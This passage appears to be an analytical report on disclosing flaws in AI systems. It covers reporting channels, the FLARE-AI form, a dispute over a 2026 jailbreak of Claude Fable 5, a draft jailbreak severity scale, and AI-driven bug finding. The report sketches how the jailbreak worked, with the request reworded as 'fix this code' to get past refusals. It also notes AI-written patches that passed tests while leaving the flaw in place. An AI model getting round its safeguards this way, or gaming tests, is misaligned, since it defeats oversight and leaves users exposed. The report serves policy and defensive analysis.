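If the companies don't answer, she can report the flaw to CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon group that coordinates disclosure among software vendors. Its form covers any company's system and has 13 required fields. It also accepts anonymous reports, which only three of the 12 reporting systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey do. Anonymity may matter to someone who broke a company's terms of service while testing, though an anonymous reporter can't easily collect a bounty.

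In January 2025, CERT/CC published a Vulnerability Note about a jailbreak that worked on ChatGPT, and that April another about two jailbreaks that affected several companies' models. It can therefore help with a case like hers, but it can't make a developer change a model, and it may not be able to give the flaw a CVE number.

Few AI researchers seem to know about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that AI researchers were even less aware of them than software security experts were. Many also didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reporting channels.

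### A standard report

Researchers have been trying to repair this system since at least 2024, when Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's paper on coordinated flaw disclosure proposed that developers document what a model is for, so that a finder can show where it falls short. An independent panel would settle disputes between the finder and the developer. Hundreds of people then tried out these ideas on a language model at the hacker conference DEF CON. The trial showed that outsiders could file useful reports, but it didn't test an independent panel because the Allen Institute for AI, which built the model, judged the reports itself.

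In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and 32 co-authors designed a standard flaw report. Longpre and Appel summarise its contents:

- the system that has the flaw
- the relevant dates and times
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first

They also recommend that a report of a flaw in a model's answers state how often the bad answer appears across relevant prompts. This would help with Google's problem, because if a researcher writes that her attack worked in 3 of 300 tries, Google's staff will know not to give up after 20.

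Developers also need to know which product the researcher tested. Anthropic sells Claude in several versions, on its own website and through other companies' software, and a filter may be active in one place but missing in another. Longpre and colleagues found that most forms have a field for the model's name but no standard fields for its version or how the researcher accessed it. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms have a field for whether she has published the flaw or plans to soon, although recipients said they needed this to decide which reports were urgent.

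For flaws that several models share, the 2025 paper proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would send each report it received to everyone who might have to act, including developers, sites that host the models, companies that build apps on the models, and government agencies. It would also set the embargo and handle requests to extend it. CERT/CC does similar work for software, though the list of recipients would be harder to compile for AI flaws.

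### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is an attempt to build part of that system. It is a free online form for reporting any flaw in a general-purpose AI system. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already hurt anyone, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In many countries it is illegal to possess this material, even as evidence, so a reporter who answers yes to the third question is directed to the right authorities and can't submit it through the form.

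Everyone else fills in six required fields and can complete up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a report that a computer can sort and suggests developers, coordinators and databases to send it to. The reporter chooses among them or downloads the file. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy, so a thief can't steal a collection of unfixed flaws from it.

This could save a researcher a lot of form-filling. By Longpre and colleagues' counts, someone who files with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's content form and CERT/CC fills in at least 32 required fields. Reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). But the researcher would still have to test the attack on each company's model, which may take longer than filling in the forms.

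The paper describes a tool that can send a report to dozens of organisations, but the demo that Zhu and colleagues released in July delivered reports to only a few. One of its connections is to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating vendors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Specialists there review each report and contact the affected companies if they think it is warranted.

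The evidence that FLARE-AI works comes from trials of early prototypes. Security researchers used them to report real flaws they had found before, and their complaints about confusing terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes. Longpre and colleagues leave for future research whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Even if FLARE-AI delivers every report, a company could send an automatic reply and then do nothing.

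### A clearinghouse with more authority

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to check submitters' identities, test each jailbreak against a common standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help submitters publish their findings and would pay them from a fund that the developers finance. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the developer took to fix them.

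Those figures could put useful pressure on slow companies, much as Project Zero's deadlines do on software vendors. A finder would also need to convince one recipient instead of four, and wouldn't have to rely on a company to grade a report that embarrasses it.

But the clearinghouse would have problems that FLARE-AI avoids. To test jailbreaks, it would have to store ones that work, and probably some of the dangerous answers they produce, which would make it a target for thieves and spies. It would also depend on money from the companies whose failures it published, so it would need protection against a company that threatened to stop paying, and SpaceXAI might not join.

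Nobody has built this clearinghouse yet. Carnegie Mellon University says that recent federal initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and that CERT/CC and FLARE-AI could be part of one. But a body that deals only with cybersecurity might not accept a report of a jailbreak about biological weapons.

### Sale, posting or silence?

A finder who can't report a jailbreak on reasonable terms might post it online, keep quiet or sell it. Posting is the easiest of these to observe. Longpre and colleagues say many jailbreaks appear on social media partly because reporting channels are hard to find. But some people would post for the attention whatever the companies offered, and nobody has counted how many of those who posted had tried to report first.

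Unreported flaws are harder to observe, and the evidence for them is mostly testimony. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI threats at Carnegie Mellon and advised FLARE-AI, thinks many flaws have probably gone unreported. Longpre and Appel say many researchers either don't report flaws or tell only one of the affected developers. One commenter on the technology forum Hacker News said OpenAI's biology bounty matched their interests, but an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". McIlvenny, Longpre and Appel all helped build the new reporting system, so they have some reason to stress the problem, but they have also talked to many of the people involved. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing how many reports it gets through its open cyber programme and its closed biology bounty.

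There is no comparable evidence that bad channels lead to sales. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to Anthropic the view that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell a jailbreak on a black market. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic made the narrower claim that if jailbreaks turned out to be worth more than its bounties, "this may undermine the efficacy of the bug bounty program". Besides having outside firms watch for sales, it planned to count active participants in the bounty program. It might respond by raising the bounty or recruiting more researchers.

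That passage is about a bounty that pays too little, not researchers who have no channel. It describes what Anthropic would do if it found a market, without claiming that one exists. The broader argument is still reasonable, since someone who can't collect a bounty gives up less by selling. But a larger bounty wouldn't change that incentive for a researcher whose application the company rejected.

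## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

The developer usually decides how serious a jailbreak is, and a finder who disagrees can do little about it. But in June 2026, after Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, the US government overruled Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor. The government treated the finding as a threat to national security, and the model went offline worldwide for almost three weeks.

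### Pliny's claims

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it for defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public. When its classifiers detect a dangerous request about hacking or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

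Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, already public information. It said that Pliny had got past the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

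Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, disagreed, writing that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". The disagreement is partly about what counts as a bypass. Pliny apparently got answers that the model was supposed to refuse, while Anthropic counts only answers that would help someone do serious harm. 0din said that month that it held eleven Fable 5 jailbreaks, but that number is hard to interpret for the same reason.

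### Amazon's report

The report that led to the government's order came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says Amazon's researchers told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* said that a jailbreak claim by another researcher had also alarmed officials.

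An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had turned both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

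Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. It also noted that the letter did not explain which of those uses the models made possible.

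David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the fullest public explanation. He wrote on X that the jailbreak got past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to the summary of his argument in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. A source close to Anthropic denied in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Amodei had refused.

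Sacks had a reasonable point about the stakes. Safeguards are the main difference between Fable 5 and a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public, so a hole in them could matter more than the same hole in a weaker model. But that depends on whether Amazon's technique gave access to abilities that weaker models lack.

### "Fix this code"

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer. She described the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security. The researchers asked three Claude models to look for security problems in open-source code with known vulnerabilities and in new code where they had planted some. Fable 5 declined, but complied when the researchers changed the request to "fix this code". They then turned the output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts that tested the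 patches. Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work, and that no developer could block it without making the model worse at repairing software.

Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but they had not seen the report, so their support adds little to her reading of it.

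Later tests supported her. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

Anthropic called this an intrusion into its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. That description fits the bug-finding better than the exploit. The company's published list of what Fable 5 should block includes exploit development, with no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. The tests also show only that the answers Amazon got were ordinary. Someone might still be able to use the same wording on code with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model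 would notice.

But the government has not shown that this could happen. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. No public evidence shows that Amazon found a serious flaw in them, though even strong safeguards can have one.

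### The cost of the repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported.

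Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this, and objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders do such work all day. If she and Anthropic were right about the report, the repair made the product worse for many users and did little to stop attackers. Overrating the severity of a jailbreak can therefore do harm too, even if underrating it could do far more.

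### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It was working on the scale with other Glasswing members, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
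| Breadth | How many different hacking tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

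The sum of the scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, the grader rates it CJS-0 without scoring its other qualities.

Graders can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer can't fix it soon, or because attackers could combine it with another jailbreak. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) includes examples of different levels. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, while a prompt that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

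### One bug, two scores

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a free Java library that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. The vulnerability became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

If someone had jailbroken a model and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into many servers whose owners didn't know they were exposed, so Anthropic rates that hypothetical jailbreak as severe. A jailbreak that produces the same answer today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains no new capability. The rating would stay at CJS-0 even if the prompt worked every time and everyone knew about it.

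The low score means that the jailbreak adds nothing to the danger from Log4Shell, which still threatens unpatched servers. Added danger is the right thing to measure when a developer is deciding whether to withdraw a model.

But because the scale compares a jailbreak with what attackers already have, a score can fall when the world gets more dangerous. If a rival released a model that hacks as well as Fable 5 but has weak safeguards, jailbreaking Fable 5 would give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, and the scores of its jailbreaks would drop towards CJS-0. Anthropic's draft compares jailbreaks with "publicly deployed resources" but doesn't make clear whether these include other models that attackers must first jailbreak, which could matter a lot. In July the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Fable 5, by then with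 its new classifier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak.

### Would the scale have settled the June dispute?

Anthropic and Sacks could have used the same scale and still disagreed about how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. On Anthropic's evidence, it would have been CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. If Sacks was right that it gave access to Mythos's special abilities, it would have scored high for capability gain and perhaps been rated near the top of the scale.

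With the scale, they would at least have known what to test. Anthropic had already compared the results with those from other public models on the day of the order, and the government could have asked an independent laboratory to repeat the comparison and try the technique on harder bugs. That would have taken longer than 90 minutes, but probably much less than the two and a half weeks the controls lasted.

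### Problems with the draft

A low severity score lets a developer keep selling the model, put off an expensive repair and avoid alarming the government. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have trouble winning trust. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute the severity of outsiders' findings, which suggests that this is a practical worry.

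The rule against lowering a score stops a company from overriding a total it dislikes, but the company still chooses the numbers that go into that total. It can decide that the capability gain is zero, which ends the grading before anyone looks at the other axes.

Adding the scores can also understate how dangerous a jailbreak is. Suppose one jailbreak gets the top score of 4 for capability gain and 0 on every other axis. The zeros reflect that it exposes a single vulnerability, takes great skill to use and is known only to a trusted reporter. Another jailbreak scores 1 on each axis. Both total 4, so both get the same provisional level, though the first might let an expert attack a power grid. The grader could raise the first jailbreak's level, but the draft doesn't require this or specify who decides when the developer and the finder disagree.

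Discoverability is the most awkward axis for someone deciding whether to report. It makes sense as a measure of urgency, because a secret technique leaves more time for a repair. But a finding scores lower if the researcher keeps it quiet than if she posts it online. If a company used the scale to decide which reports to fix first, a researcher whose report was neglected would have a new reason to publish. If it also used the scale to set bounties, she would earn less by keeping quiet. Anthropic hasn't proposed that, and its cyber programme doesn't pay.

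Secrecy is also weak evidence that nobody else knows a technique, as the near-simultaneous discovery of Carlini's attack on OpenAI's models showed. The axis can also give the same technique opposite scores. Amazon's finding, "Fix this code", would get the full score because it is so obvious that it might as well have been public, but it would get a zero if a trusted reporter had kept it confidential. It would be better to score how hard a technique is to find and to record separately who already has it.

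### What software scoring has learned

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Like the CVE catalogue's definition of a vulnerability, CVSS fits jailbreaks badly because it mainly measures damage to the system itself. Anthropic's scale and CVSS also treat time differently. Log4Shell still has a CVSS base score of 10, years after its discovery, because that score describes the bug, not what attackers gain by finding it again.

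Resilient Cyber points out that CVSS base scores, which are fixed, leave out whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability. It cites research finding that companies that choose repairs by CVSS severity alone do no better than if they chose at random. The US government has stopped using CVSS to set its agencies' repair deadlines. Anthropic's draft avoids part of the problem because it accounts for what attackers already have, but not for where the model is running. The same jailbreak might only embarrass the owner of a customer-service bot but could do great damage through an agent that controls a company's servers.

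Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to run the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. That project's founding members include the essay's author and people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence without removing it.

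In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, proposed its own CVSS-style system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale should make it harder for one company to call a jailbreak minor when another would call it critical. But the Forum's members all sell models, so they share an interest in low scores.

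An outside laboratory could do the most important part of the grading without seeing a developer's secrets. It would need the finder's technique, access to the jailbroken model and a set of hacking tasks to test on that model and its competitors. Neither the developer nor the government would have to rely on the other's judgment of what the jailbreak adds.

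## Does AI-driven bug finding weaken the case for private reporting?

AI tools weaken the case for long embargoes more than the case for private reporting. An embargo protects users only while nobody else knows about the flaw, and if one researcher can find it with a language model, so can anyone else with a similar model. But the same tools overwhelm the people who write fixes, and publishing a flaw before a fix exists usually helps attackers more than users.

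### How often does somebody else find the same bug?

Long embargoes made sense when rediscovery was rare. In Ablon and Bogart's data, about one vulnerability in five became public within a year, which works out to about 5% within 90 days. If AI tools made rediscovery ten times as frequent, the chance that somebody else would find a given flaw would be about 17% within 30 days and more than 40% within 90 days. The tenfold increase is an assumption, because nobody has published a current rate.

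There is good evidence that the rate has risen, though. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in an academic test called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

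Duplicate findings are more direct evidence. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Patrick Garrity counted the duplicates for the security company VulnCheck in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger listed two on 8 September and more than 1,650, over a fifth of all its entries, by 2 November. Garrity's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the bug first.

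That probably explains part of the jump. But Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so it may have labelled months of duplicates at once. Some of the duplicates may also be bugs its own models found twice. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also says rediscovery is increasing, but gives no figure.

Faster rediscovery justifies a shorter deadline only if the deadline makes the vendor work faster, or if users can protect themselves without a patch. Suppose a vendor needs 60 days to fix a flaw whatever the deadline is. At the tenfold rate, somebody else has about a 30% chance of finding it before the patch. If the original finder publishes on day 30, every attacker can read about it a month before the patch.

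### Attackers work from patches

Google's threat analysts found that attackers used 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The analysts attribute the increase to faster attacks on dangerous flaws, not to more new zero-days (Greig, 2026). They think attackers may find it easier to have a model compare the patched and unpatched versions of a program than to look for a new flaw.

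The monthly averages in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (Woollacott, 2026) support this. Exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while zero-days rose only from 8 to 11. By subtraction, exploited flaws that were already known rose from about 2.5 a month to 7.

If attackers were regularly finding flaws during embargoes, zero-day attacks should have risen more steeply. Some zero-day attacks go unnoticed, so the figures can't rule out that attackers are doing this. But they suggest that users are currently most at risk after the patch or the details come out, which supports installing updates quickly more than publishing flaws sooner.

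Attacks can begin within a day. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free program for managing patient records. In November VulnCheck published many new OpenEMR flaws and set up decoy servers in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began using five of the flaws against the decoys within 24 hours of the flaws getting CVE numbers. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. Attackers used only six of the more than 100 OpenEMR flaws published that month, but a clinic could not have known in advance which six.

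### A hundred thousand vulnerabilities

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the organisations that number vulnerabilities had recorded more than 100,000 for the year by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with AI's help. It also says the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick.

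If 1.4% of flaws are exploited, doubling the total raises the number exploited from about 700 to about 1,400. Cisco's security researchers found a smaller increase in exploited flaws. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited ones rose 37%. The counts differ partly because each organisation looks for attacks in different places. For instance, none of the OpenEMR flaws was on the government's list when VulnCheck described the attacks.

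Vendors still have to deal with the other 98.6%. Before June, Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month. In October it published 1,415, and attackers had exploited one of the vulnerabilities they covered.

Some people therefore want deadlines to depend on how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw, an idea that CyberScoop's *Zero days, zero order* raised in June. Silvanovich rejects the similar idea of basing them on severity, because severity affects the damage a flaw can do but not the chance that an attacker finds it. That is true, but the danger to users depends on both. A vendor that can fix only ten bugs this month should fix the ten most harmful ones, even if attackers are equally likely to find the rest.

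### Why maintainers can't keep up

Garrity analyzed Anthropic's ledger and found 4,866 flaws that the company had reported but maintainers had not fixed, and only 217 marked as fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source programs.

The ledger probably makes the gap look worse than it is. On the same date, Anthropic counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. Garrity has traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's 217 fixes. He also compares those fixes with Anthropic's 37,966 findings, but most of the findings are candidates that no human had checked, and maintainers can't fix bugs that haven't been reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) concluded that only part of his criticism is justified. Even by Anthropic's count,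 though, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known fix.

Another delay comes before a bug is reported. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates by November. Anthropic says it and these firms have confirmed many bugs they haven't had the capacity to report. These bugs have no deadline yet, and somebody else may find them before they are reported.

Maintainers disagree about whether to keep handling AI-found flaws privately. In April, on a public open-source security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found this way, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. He also worried that AI companies might train on what people type into their models, so a maintainer who used one to write a patch could help other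 users find the flaw.

Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that it matters how the finder used the model. Someone running a small free model on a home computer has probably found a bug that many others can find, but a company that spent tens of thousands of dollars on the search may have found one that few others can. Dahlman also thought that dropping embargoes would slow maintainers down, because each publication would pull them away from other work. He wanted them to have to drop everything only when there "is actually a fire".

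Dahlman's distinction is more useful than a fixed rule for all AI-found bugs, but a maintainer would have to trust the finder's account of what the search cost. Before reporting, a finder could repeat the search with a cheap public model. If that model also finds the bug, the case for a short embargo is much stronger.

Anthropic argues that maintainers can work faster because models now help write fixes. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complicated, high-impact vulnerabilities. Both models had a low rate of complete fixes. They often blocked only some of the attack routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake. Newer models may do better, and most bugs are simpler than these six. But a skilled person still has to check the patch, and such people are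 already the bottleneck.

The pressure may ease if, as Cisco's researchers expect, the surge levels off once AI tools have worked through old code. The present backlog would then be large but finite. Dahlman is less hopeful, because old software contains an "almost uncountable" number of vulnerabilities and models keep writing new insecure code. If Cisco is right, each private report and fix brings software closer to being hard to attack, so spending heavily on repairs for a few years makes sense. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, makes a similar case for coordinated national and international repair work in an article whose abstract appears in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026).

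### How AI companies report the bugs they find

AI companies now report large numbers of flaws in other people's software, so their disclosure policies matter. Anthropic will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws reported from 1 January 2027. OpenAI has no fixed deadline.

| Policy | Serious flaws | Other flaws | Wait for full details after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |
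| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 30 days | 45 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days | 90 days | None beyond the deadline |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 30 days | 30 days | None beyond the deadline |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline | No fixed wait |

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) said that its models would find more bugs of increasing complexity, which might take longer to fix. Anthropic also cites improving models, but concludes that vendors should get less time. Both have a point, since a stronger model can find harder bugs and also makes it easier for others to find them. But OpenAI wrote this in June 2025, before the flood of 2026, and the argument for patience looks weaker now.

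Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each automated finding before OpenAI reports it privately. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw, or the vendor can't be reached or isn't acting diligently. The policy doesn't give the vendor a date to plan for. Project Zero adopted deadlines because vendors were often slow without them.

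Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines that can be adjusted. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, with a possible seven-day extension. If a maintainer hasn't answered within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. Anthropic also promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large batch of reports. When the two sides disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who rates a serious bug as moderate gets 45 days instead of 30.

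Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about how long to wait after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a vendor fixes a serious flaw on day 20, Anthropic will normally wait until day 50, while Project Zero would publish on day 30 under its 2028 rule. Anthropic wants to give users time to install the patch. Silvanovich argues that the wait creates a false sense of secrecy because attackers can get the details from the patch itself. The wait probably does little against skilled attackers, but it may slow down those who need a published explanation.

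Anthropic hasn't kept strictly to its existing deadline. In June, when its policy still promised publication after 90 days, VulnCheck noticed ten findings that were overdue for publication. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was holding overdue reports of serious flaws and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. Each extension may have been justified, but a deadline that a company often extends puts less pressure on vendors.

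The new deadlines also don't cover AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to these findings.

Vendors warned Project Zero about two other side effects of short deadlines. A vendor may fix bugs with deadlines before more serious bugs without them, or decide it can't meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero is cutting its deadline in stages partly for these reasons. Anthropic is cutting its deadline all at once, with about six weeks' notice, and many of its reports go to volunteers with far fewer resources than the big vendors Project Zero consulted.

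### Bounties under strain

Language models also make it easy to write convincing but false bug reports. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, confirmed more than 15% of the reports to their bounty programme before such reports surged and under 5% in 2025, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026). The project stopped paying bounties in early 2026, and Google restricted its rewards for flaws in open-source software.

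Anthropic says that maintainers now get high-quality reports instead of "mostly slop". Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had a more mixed experience with the company's own reports. By early November he had received 45 and examined 34. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and he was undecided on the other nine. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirm 94% of what they check, but OSS Scanner skips human review and leaves the checking to maintainers, so a much lower rate there isn't surprising.

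Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit has to wait 30 days or request an increase. Bynario, a seven-person security company, reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025, then used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks. When it tried to report five of them, the limit initially blocked it. One exploit let somebody with permission to view a Mac's screen remotely take full control of the machine. Apple later contacted Bynario.

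Limiting how many reports researchers can submit is a reasonable response to thousands of bad reports, but it works badly for a small team that suddenly has 50 good ones. Apple could exempt researchers with a record of valid reports. That would help Bynario, but a newcomer would still have to wait, and someone else might find the same flaw in the meantime.

### Will finders go to brokers instead?

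Bynario's macOS exploit was reportedly worth up to $200,000 on the black market, within the range of asking prices that Kaspersky's researchers saw for similar Windows exploits. Bynario didn't sell it. These sources contain no documented case of anyone selling a flaw because a bounty had closed or a vendor had turned a report away, so the idea that the flood of reports drives finders to brokers is conjecture.

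AI-driven bug finding plausibly weakens the case for private reporting, because duplicates and closed bounties make reporting less rewarding, though this is conjecture. In the earlier break-even example, selling paid more than reporting only if the offer was above $171,200. That threshold falls to $140,000 if the bounty closes, and to $100,000 if someone else has also reported the flaw first and taken the credit.

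But rediscovery hurts sellers too. Buyers usually pay in stages over 60 days, and at Ablon and Bogart's first-year rate of public rediscovery, a seller could expect to collect almost 99% of the price. If public rediscovery were ten times as frequent, she could expect about 88%, and the buyer would probably offer less to begin with because the exploit might not last.

Whether AI-driven bug finding will make exploits cheaper is also uncertain. More people can find bugs, and the labour in each exploit should cost less. But vendors are also fixing bugs much faster. The last two versions of Chrome before August 2026 fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Reliable exploits for products that many people search for bugs could therefore become rarer and more expensive, while exploits for neglected software become cheap. Buyers may also need to buy more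 exploits if each one stops working sooner. Brokers still advertise millions of dollars for phone exploits, but too few recent sales are on record to show which way prices are moving.

Telling nobody about a flaw has become harder to defend. The finder could once assume that it would probably stay hidden for years. If others can now find it with the same tools, silence leaves users exposed and prompts nobody to start a fix.
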